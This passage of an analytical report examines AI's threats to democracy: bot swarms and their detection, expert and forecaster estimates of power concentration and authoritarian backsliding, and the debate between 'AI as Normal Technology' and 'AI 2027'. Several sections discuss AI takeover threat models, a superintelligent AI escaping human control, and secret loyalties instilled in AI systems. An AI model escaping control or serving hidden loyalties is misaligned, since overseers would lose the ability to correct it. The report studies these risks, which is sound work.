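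The best evidence for scepticism about swarms comes from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite this result, reply that human staff limited the campaign and that AI would remove those limits. But swarms would still have to compete for scarce attention, as election fakes do, and the little-noticed Iranian comments of 2026 suggest this.

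The argument from scarce attention is much weaker for institutions, because officials often have a legal duty to deal with messages that a voter could ignore. Britain's information regulator says that a request drafted by AI still counts as a request. The vaping consultation is the strongest evidence that institutions are vulnerable. Machines produced 76% of the responses, and only the few officials counting them had to be fooled. Those officials noticed, but a local council without screening software might not have.

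AI can also improve public debate. It can help people make a proper complaint when they write poorly or have little time. Some of the extra letters in Britain must come from people who had good reasons to complain but used to give up. Persuasive chatbots could correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments with thousands of participants in which people preferred an AI mediator's summaries of their group's common ground to those of human mediators.

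Taiwan tried something similar on a real policy in 2024, when it brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. AI combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law, with support from several parties, that made platforms liable for the fakes, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Because of that liability, the fall is better evidence for the law than for the AI. But the case shows that AI can help a government hear from citizens quickly. Random selection also made it very difficult for a swarm to take part.

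Whether AI helps or harms depends partly on how a government asks for people's views. Some online platforms have participants vote on short statements, then highlight the ones that opposing groups both support. Submitting many versions of the same argument gains little on such a platform, though large numbers of fake voters could still distort the result.

### Detecting coordination, proving personhood and tracing origins

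*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, recommends that platforms look for unlikely patterns in how accounts behave together, because AI can word every post differently. Genuine protest movements also post in sudden bursts, so mistakes are inevitable. If 1% of a million accounts belonged to swarms, a detector that caught 90% of them but also flagged 2% of real users would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real people. Labelling suspicious posts or showing them to fewer users would therefore be safer than banning accounts automatically.

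Platforms may also have a financial reason not to detect fake accounts, which make a platform look busier and can raise its advertising income. Outside researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. Governments could require detection, but a government that controlled it might label its opponents as bots. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend public audits and a network of independent groups that would share evidence of manipulation.

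Proof of personhood would let people show they are real, ideally without revealing who they are. Combined with a limit on submissions, it would make faking a crowd much more expensive. But millions of people online have no official identification, criminals can hijack or rent verified accounts, and dissidents may not trust a promise of anonymity. Requiring it seems reasonable for consultations where the number of responses matters, but dangerous for all online speech.

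Provenance records show where a document or video came from and whether anyone has altered it. An election commission could sign its announcements cryptographically so that newspapers could quickly reject forgeries. The signature would not prove that the announcement was true. Most genuine posts by ordinary people would be unsigned, so the lack of a signature on a post would prove very little.

If a real person sent the longest complaint that the council lawyers' association knows of, which ran to about 200 pages, none of these tools would have stopped it. Some ombudsmen now limit the length of complaints, and one MP's office has stopped answering campaigns that let people send a ready-made email with one click, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. These limits save time, but they are hardest on people whose complicated problems take more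 space to explain.

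## What expert panels and forecasters estimate

No country has yet lost its democracy to an AI-backed takeover, so researchers cannot calculate the risk from past cases and have asked experts for estimates instead. Surveys of AI specialists go back at least to 2009, and a large one in 2023 covered the social consequences of advanced AI as well as the speed of progress. But according to Saeri and colleagues, whose MIT study covers 24 dangers, few earlier surveys compared one danger with another. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a separate panel's estimates of how many of the world's largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040.

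The MIT panel estimated the chance of catastrophes of many kinds, including financial ones, and the forecasters' most alarming figure applies only if AI progresses very fast. Neither panel estimated how likely AI is to end democracy.

### The MIT panel and its question

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed either at least three substantial research contributions or at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a think tank or a government agency. Almost half worked at universities, twelve in government and nine at leading AI companies.

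The Delphi survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. In the later rounds, experts could read one another's written reasons, and in the final round they also received AI-written summaries of the comments on severity.

For each risk, researchers led by MIT FutureTech asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from 2025 to 2030. Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations would carry on as before, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

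Experts gave these estimates only for risks they said they knew about, so each figure comes from far fewer than 272 people. The table shows the four risks most relevant to democracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
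| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 7% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | More than 5% | More than 5% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | More than 5% | More than 5% |

For the last two risks, the table gives the minimum that Saeri and colleagues report for all 24 risks. The 7% figure for false information comes from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site.

The category names can mislead. "False information" covers errors that AI systems inadvertently make or spread. Deliberate propaganda belongs under disinformation, which also includes surveillance and censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" means people see only what fits their existing beliefs, until they no longer share basic facts with others. The 12.8% therefore mostly concerns AI errors. The disinformation category better fits election manipulation and an elected leader's use of AI to spy on opponents.

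All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that worried them most. Among them, 23.5% picked concentration of power, 22.1% disinformation and 21.6% loss of consensus reality. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so experts picked these three nearly twice as often as they would have by chance. These percentages measure how many experts picked a risk, so a risk could worry every expert and still have a low probability.

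### What the averages and ranges mean

The 18.0% for concentration of power is an average, which a minority of very worried experts can raise a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 64 of the 80 experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 16 gave 70%. The average would be 18% ((64 × 5 + 16 × 70) / 80 = 18), but the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, would be 5%.

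The real answers may have looked quite different, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe and that concentration of power was among the more disputed risks. They tested for consensus in other parts of the survey but not in the severity estimates. It would therefore be wrong to say that experts agree on 18%.

The confidence interval does not show this disagreement either. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so it shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. It does not mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of being between 12.1% and 24.8%. If the whole panel shared a mistaken assumption, the interval could be narrow and still exclude the true risk.

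Experts thought that reasonable precautions would help less with concentrated power than with some other risks. They estimated that precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power by about two fifths, from 18% to 11%, and the chance of one from racing between AI developers by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. The researchers described the precautions in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies, and the 11% is not a forecast of what any particular law would achieve.

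Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. They also warn that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

### Why 18% is not the chance of democratic collapse

Many kinds of harm can count as a catastrophe in this study. The financial threshold of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, may be the easiest to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but an expert who added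 up several years of damage could reach the threshold without expecting any change in how countries are governed.

The instructions made such answers more likely. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest severity level whenever several kinds of harm were possible. Suppose an expert saw a 15% chance that concentrated power would cause more than $100 billion in losses and a 4% chance that it would cause global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. Suppose also that half of the political catastrophes would involve losses that large. The expert would then report a 17% chance of catastrophe (15 + 4 − 2 = 17). Anyone who read that as the chance of democratic collapse or lock-in would overestimate it about fourfold.

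If the experts followed the instructions, they put the chance that concentrated power will cause global democratic collapse or lock-in before late 2030 at no more than 18% on average. That limit does not apply to the end of democracy in a single country, because the scale puts an authoritarian takeover of that kind at level 4. An expert could think AI quite likely to help a dictator take over a mid-sized country and still give only 1% to level 5.

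The definition of the risk also covers more than tyranny. It includes the concentration of power and resources in a few hands, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". A world with a few very rich AI companies would fit that description even if its courts worked and its elections were fair.

The experts' written comments confirm that they had different harms in mind. PPC Land cites one who judged the concentration of power partly by the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, which is about 38%. On false information, one expert considered the cost of scams and doubted that any amount of money could keep losses below $100 billion over five years, while another argued that false information was keeping fascist governments in power. On disinformation, one wrote that AI-assisted operations in Russia and Ukraine had already led to deaths. Another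 wrote about democratic norms and thought the potential to undermine elections was overwhelmingly high, but expected transparency rules and limits on access to help a lot.

Peter Slattery, who co-authored the study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results identify what experts think deserves attention now, and that the researchers aren't predicting that these things will definitely happen.

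### Why the categories cannot be added

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe through concentrated power (estimated at 18%), false information (12.8%) or both depends on how likely the two are to happen together. If they could never happen together, the chance of at least one would be 30.8%. If they were independent, it would be about 28.5% (1 − 0.82 × 0.872 ≈ 0.285). If every catastrophe from false information were also a catastrophe from concentrated power, it would be 18%.

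The study's risk categories probably overlap, so adding their probabilities would overstate the overall chance of catastrophe. For example, a president might use AI to watch his opponents, spread lies about the judges who ruled against him and then seize their powers. The resulting disaster could belong to at least three categories, and adding their probabilities would count it three times. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those alone add up to at least 180%, though a probability can't exceed 100%.

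Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen, and they warn against concluding from their results that the chance is high.

### Forecasts for the ten largest economies

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question with a clearer connection to democracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including people from industry and academia, who make monthly forecasts precise enough for events to prove them wrong. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

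Experts and superforecasters estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian on the EIU's Democracy Index by 2040. China and Russia currently do. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two.

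The institute also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In that case, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten countries would be authoritarian, which the institute describes as two of the eight democracies backsliding. The median expert gave a 5% chance that five or more would be authoritarian.

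Experts who expected higher numbers argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would make more political outcomes possible, and that most of the new ones would be less democratic. Their reasoning is close to the argument that AI could help an elected leader escape checks on his power, and it doesn't depend on robot armies.

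The forecast of two is compatible with the 25%, because a median forecast can leave a considerable chance of something worse. For example, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance of two authoritarian states, 20% of three and 20% of four or more would still have a median forecast of two. The institute's published highlights give the 25% for experts but no equivalent for superforecasters. They also include no matching figure for slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, so they don't show how much of the 25% is due to rapid progress.

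### What the 25% counts

The forecast is for at least two of the eight democracies becoming authoritarian, so it doesn't give the risk for any particular one. If the risks were equal and independent, a 25% chance that at least two became authoritarian would imply about a 12% chance for each country and about a 64% chance that at least one did. But the risks are probably linked, because the same technology would reach every country and one leader could copy another. In the extreme case where no country ever became authoritarian alone, the chance that at least one did would be only 25%.

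The number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies could also change without any democracy becoming authoritarian. If the question covers whichever economies are largest in 2040, a fast-growing autocracy might displace Canada or Italy.

The index classes a country as "authoritarian" only if it scores 4 or less out of 10, and as a "hybrid regime" if it scores between 4 and 6. The United States scored 7.65 in 2025, down 0.2 points in a year. At that pace it would take about 18 years to reach 4, which is after the 2040 deadline. Several large democracies could become hybrid regimes with seriously unfair elections, and the count would still be two. EIU describes full democracies as extremely stable, so falls this large within 14 years would break with the recent record.

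Forecasters using V-Dem's categories instead would have had to start with at least three autocracies, because V-Dem began classifying India as an electoral autocracy in 2021.

Another Wave 9 question shows how strictly such definitions can apply. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, though many people would call it a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

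### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

The 25% forecast applies only if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slower, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Calculating an overall probability also requires estimates of how likely rapid progress is and how likely the outcome is without it.

A different Wave 9 question provides the simplest example. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event happens, experts saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 15.5% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155). Superforecasters gave 70% for 2050 and the same 25% for 2031, which results in 17.5%. Multiplying is enough here because any event that happens by 2031 has also happened by 2050.

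The democracy forecast needs an extra step, because large democracies could also fall without rapid AI progress. The overall chance is the sum of two parts:

(chance of rapid progress × chance of the outcome if progress is rapid) + (chance of slower progress × chance of the outcome if progress is slower)

Aigazine, a news site, reports that the panel's experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%. With a 25% chance of two more authoritarian states in that case, rapid progress would contribute 5.75 percentage points to the overall chance (0.23 × 0.25 = 0.0575). The contribution of slower progress requires a guess. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If the risk to democracy fell by the same factor of five, the chance of two more authoritarian states would be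 5% with slower progress. That would add 3.85 points (0.77 × 0.05 = 0.0385), for a total of about 9.6%.

The next table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. The first two rows use the reported forecast of 23%, and every row uses 25% for rapid progress. The other inputs are invented.

| Chance of rapid progress | Chance of two more authoritarian states if progress is slower | Overall chance |
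|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2% | 7.3% |
| 23% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% | 21% |

The estimates in this table depend most on the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain should stay close to 25%, while one who finds it implausible can mostly ignore that figure. The 23% may also be out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel made new forecasts of when AI would match human abilities and revisited earlier ones about its effect on society.

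These totals are approximations even if every input is current. The expert with the middle answer on the speed of AI may not have the middle answer on democracy, so multiplying the two medians may not match any expert's own estimate. A better method would calculate the total for each expert and then take the median.

A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effects of AI. Rapid progress might be more likely if great powers are racing each other and governments have dropped most of their rules, and those conditions could damage democracy on their own. Some of the difference between the fast and slow scenarios would then have causes other than AI. The institute acknowledges that its comparison of scenarios only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

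### A survey of concerns in Europe

The European survey by Ojanen and colleagues was also a Delphi study and reports its results as percentages, so it can be mistaken for a forecast. In mid-2024 the researchers invited 203 specialists in AI policy, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The participants came mainly from universities, think tanks and European Union institutions.

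When the researchers asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation, 41% about discrimination by algorithms and 32% about economic disruption. The panel had 22 members, so these figures represent about 12, ten, nine and seven people. One more person would raise any of them by four to five points, so the order of the top two could easily have been different.

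The European survey's 55% and the MIT study's 18% therefore measure different things. The 55% is the share of a small group of experts that was worried about concentrated power, and it would be the same whether those 12 people thought a disaster had a 1% or a 90% chance. Even where the survey asked about likelihood, experts chose from a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

Ojanen and colleagues ran a "policy Delphi", which tries to bring out disagreements about what governments should do, and did not intend to produce probabilities. They did not show the panel its first-round answers in full, and they let new people join for the second round. In the result most relevant to democracy, experts liked one possible remedy, giving citizens more say over AI, but thought it less likely to happen and harder to achieve.

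### Coups and permanent autocracy

None of these surveys produced a probability for an AI-enabled coup. The closest estimate is Tom Davidson's guess that a coup by people using AI is about as likely as a takeover by AI itself. Turning that guess into a probability requires an estimate for AI takeover. For example, someone who accepts the guess and puts AI takeover at 20% would also put a coup at about 20%.

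Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. If that risk were spread evenly over the thousand years in which such a government might emerge, it would be about 0.5% per century. But the risk may not be even, and people who expect advanced AI soon would presumably put much more of it in this century. Caplan made this estimate long before current AI systems existed.

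The table matches each question to the MIT scale's levels for harm to democratic norms, where level 4 is an authoritarian takeover and level 5 is global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in.

| Question | Answer | Level of harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI-driven concentration of power cause a catastrophe by 2030? | 18.0% on average | 5, but deaths or financial losses could also qualify |
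| Will AI's false information cause a catastrophe by 2030? | 12.8% on average | 5, with the same caveat |
| Will disinformation or loss of consensus reality cause a catastrophe by 2030? | More than 5% for each | 5, with the same caveat |
| Will at least four of the ten largest economies be authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid? | About 25% (median expert) | 4 in each country that falls, and 5 only if the collapse becomes global or permanent |
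| Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050? | 62% (median expert) | None, because democracy could be unaffected |
| Does concentration of power especially concern European AI policy experts? | 55% of the panel | None, because the question specifies no outcome |
| Will people use AI to stage a coup? | About as likely as an AI takeover (one researcher) | 4, or 5 if it leads to lock-in |
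| Will a totalitarian world government emerge within 1,000 years and last at least as long? | 5% (one economist) | 5 |

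## Why experts disagree and how far to trust their numbers

The MIT panel's 18% estimate for concentrated power is the average belief of 80 specialists, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. The number depends on who answered the survey as well as what they know about AI. It also averages over disagreements about technology and politics that a better survey would not settle.

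### Who answers the surveys

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than AI specialists in general. Nobody knows the size of this effect, but it could be considerable. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 specialists, 200 put the chance of some catastrophe at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 12%. If 40% of the worried group and 15% of the others answer a survey, the response rate is 20%, about the same as in the MIT study, but the average among respondents is 19%.

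Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. This excludes uninformed guesses, but it may bias the ratings upward, since someone who thought concentrated power was harmless would probably not have spent years studying it. As a partial check, all 272 experts named the three risks that worried them most. Concentrated power ranked second of 24 on that question and fourth in the specialists' severity ratings, so the concern extends beyond the people who study it. Specialists also don't always rank their own subject highly. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's worries but 20th in the specialists' severity ratings.

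The panel's knowledge of politics is harder to judge. Members had to have done research or held jobs related to AI, and the criteria did not require any knowledge of coups, elections or authoritarian governments. Yet whether concentrated power would end in authoritarian lock-in depends largely on how courts, armies and parties behave. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, while most recent coups have taken place in Africa.

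### Does pessimism distort ratings of democracy?

Political scientists may have biases of their own. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts who believe democracy is declining everywhere mark down the countries they rate. Their low scores would make democracy appear to decline worldwide even if little had changed. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 334 of the experts who score countries for V-Dem.

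Of these experts, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next one. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. But they might have judged the world by the country they knew best. To find out, the researchers asked roughly half of them about global trends first, so that the subject would be on their minds when they rated their own country. On a 0-to-1 scale, this group rated their country's recent trend 0.04 points lower than the others did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

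The survey also asked experts about the trend in their country's restaurant quality. Those who had just answered the question about global democracy rated that trend 0.08 points lower, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general pessimism out of their ratings of the subject they know best. That is reasonable, but the confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings ran from 0.11 points lower to 0.02 points higher, so an effect as large as the one on restaurant ratings remains possible.

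The experts' pessimism seems to have little effect on their scores. The researchers' simulations suggest that replacing this mostly pessimistic group with an equally optimistic one would change V-Dem's measured trends by only about 3% of the scale. About 20% of the eligible experts took part, but their scores did not clearly differ from those of the others.

This evidence supports V-Dem's record of the past more than it supports anyone's forecasts. The restaurant result is a small reason for caution about forecasts, because gloom about the world affected experts' answers on a subject outside their field. It may also affect AI specialists' answers to survey questions about the future of democracy.

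### Experts, superforecasters and 2040

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, reject all probability estimates for AI catastrophes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

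Saeri and colleagues partly agree, since they list concentrated power among the risks that have no historical base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases). Political scientists do have base rates for coups and democratic breakdowns, and someone who regards AI as one more tool of government can start from those. But anyone who expects machines to replace soldiers and officials may think no past case is comparable.

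Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This may be because specialists understand how a catastrophe could happen, or because they have thought about it for so long that it seems more likely than it is. The gap did not appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 somewhat more likely than experts did, and the general public gave it only a 35% chance. But an event could count by killing as few as 50 people, so experts and superforecasters could still disagree about much worse events.

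Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers came soon enough to score. Their record shows that they weigh evidence well and are rarely overconfident, but not that they can foresee the politics of 2040, when AI and the governments using it may be very different.

The outcome in 2040 will not show which forecaster was right, because each question about that year resolves only once. One forecaster might give a 5% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian, and another might give 25%. If that doesn't happen, the result favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.27 to 1 (0.95 / 0.75). Twenty separate questions of this kind would be a much better test, because the first forecaster would expect one such outcome and the second would expect five.

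Being right about technology may also be weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published an essay on what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that his technical predictions were eerily accurate but that his predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

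Saeri and colleagues say their panel's estimates broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. For concentrated power, that is the difference between 18% and 1.8%. The panel's estimate is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it is much too rough to be a basis for deciding how much a country should spend on prevention.

### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known case for expecting slower change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

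Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, productivity statistics still showed little benefit, because factories had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work first. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave the answer away in testing. Even where people adopt AI quickly, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours.

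Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. They argue that control depends on how much power people give a system, which people can limit through audits, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled out an impact.

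"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is normal technology, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends. However, the essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address scenarios in which automated forces carry out a coup. It is also meant to describe the median outcome, and it could be right about that even if there were a 5% chance of something far worse.

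In their September 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor revise their argument, reducing it to the claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They add that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) also considers whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government action.

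*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. This matters for democracy because fake personas and stolen data can do harm long before most offices change how they work.

### How fast AI will improve and spread

The strongest opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo belongs to. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and that this will overcome most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For example, self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show that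 earlier AI learned inefficiently.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI come from outside the system itself. An AI system cannot learn how voters will respond to a new policy by redesigning itself, because somebody has to try the policy first. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In an August 2026 essay, they report early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

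The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Its scenario requires only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI rapidly.

This reply matters particularly for democracy because a president who wants to replace reluctant officials doesn't need hospitals or law firms to use AI. But frequent use of AI by officials is still far from replacing them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk interviews Narayanan about software engineering, where AI already writes most of the code. Narayanan says the number of employed engineers is still growing, because people still decide what to build and answer for the result. If government work is similar, a president would depend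 on human officials for longer than the coup scenarios assume, unless he stopped caring whether anyone was accountable.

Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the historical analogy itself. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is fair. Electricity also spread gradually, but it could not replace soldiers and obey orders they would have refused.

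### Attack, defence and adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers in many fields. Software companies can use it to find flaws in their own products before anyone exploits them, and they have better access to those products than outsiders do. For years, automated tools have found flaws faster than people can, and free access to these tools eventually strengthened security. Since May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor have been more cautious, saying that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk.

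Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters think attackers have the advantage, because old systems are hard to replace and people remain easy to deceive. A local election office with old computers would face the same difficulty. The median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $46 billion if it is slow.

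The distinction between attackers and defenders is less helpful when the threat comes from an elected government. Better AI for security helps the state resist foreign hackers, but it also helps a leader who wants to spy on the opposition. In that case, the defenders are courts, journalists and opposition parties, which usually have much less money than the government.

Experts also disagree about whether democracies would adapt in time. The institute's forecasters broadly agreed that faster progress leaves governments less time to respond, but the more optimistic ones expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a global catastrophe. Narayanan told Mounk that normal policymaking can work for AI but has to become faster, since governments took well over a decade to respond to the harms of social media. He and Kapoor also describe the American federal government as badly slowed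 by vetoes and procedure, which weakens their case for relying on it. The failed coup in South Korea gives the optimists some support, because people there responded within hours. But they recognised the threat immediately, and a slow loss of checks on power might never include such an obvious moment.

Experts still disagree about whether AI causes democratic decline or only accompanies it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI an amplifier of existing instabilities. The study of facial recognition in China fits this view, since the technology helped a government do more of what it was already doing. Kulveit and colleagues, like Davidson and his co-authors, fear instead that AI could remove rulers' need for workers, soldiers and officials. Protecting courts and the press is the best remedy if AI is only an amplifier. But if AI replaces the people rulers depend on, strong institutions may fail too,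 and countries would also need limits on what AI systems may do.

### What disagreement survives discussion

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, researchers from both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed but found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what they agreed on.

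The two groups agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control government decision-making or other critical systems, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret. Both want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also make it harder to instil secret loyalties in AI systems or to keep the best AI for a small group, although the statement does not discuss coups.

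Their main remaining disagreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival was 2030, while his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They concede that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

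The camps expect similar things in the next few years, so ordinary news will rarely be evidence for one over the other. Both camps could also be wrong where they agree, for example in expecting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

Discussion can also fail because people disagree about what the disagreement is. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as the central issue, while Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their essay because they thought outside limits mattered more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI into their premises, finds something similar in a dispute involving Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist. Part of that dispute was about whether arguments for existential risk can be tested at all, and more data cannot resolve that part because the two sides disagree about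 what would count as data.

### Precaution and its price

The case for precaution starts from the fact that a country can still adopt a technology it delayed over a false warning, but cannot undo a dictatorship that has become permanent. Waiting for clear evidence is therefore much riskier for this kind of lock-in than for most harms. One can accept this argument without trusting any particular probability.

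In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would do this by slowing research and requiring more openness from AI companies, and it would spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan centres on a verified agreement between the United States and China and is meant to keep the whole process reversible.

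Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes justified but think extraordinary measures need an exceptionally good reason. They worry most about measures that restrict people who have done no harm and bypass the normal democratic process, for example through emergency declarations. Such measures could also keep expanding. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient. A government trying to stop AI from spreading might therefore have to license models and restrict what researchers publish. The American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking.

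Precaution could even make a takeover easier. Limiting powerful AI to a few supervised companies makes the companies easier to monitor, but it also gives a few people exclusive access to the technology. The 2040 plan is meant to avoid this by spreading power, though someone would still need the authority to inspect every large data centre.

The next table uses made-up figures to show how these risks affect the decision. A safeguard costs 2 units and halves the chance of a lock-in that would do 1,000 units of damage. In the last column, the safeguard also concentrates power, which adds a 0.5% chance of lock-in.

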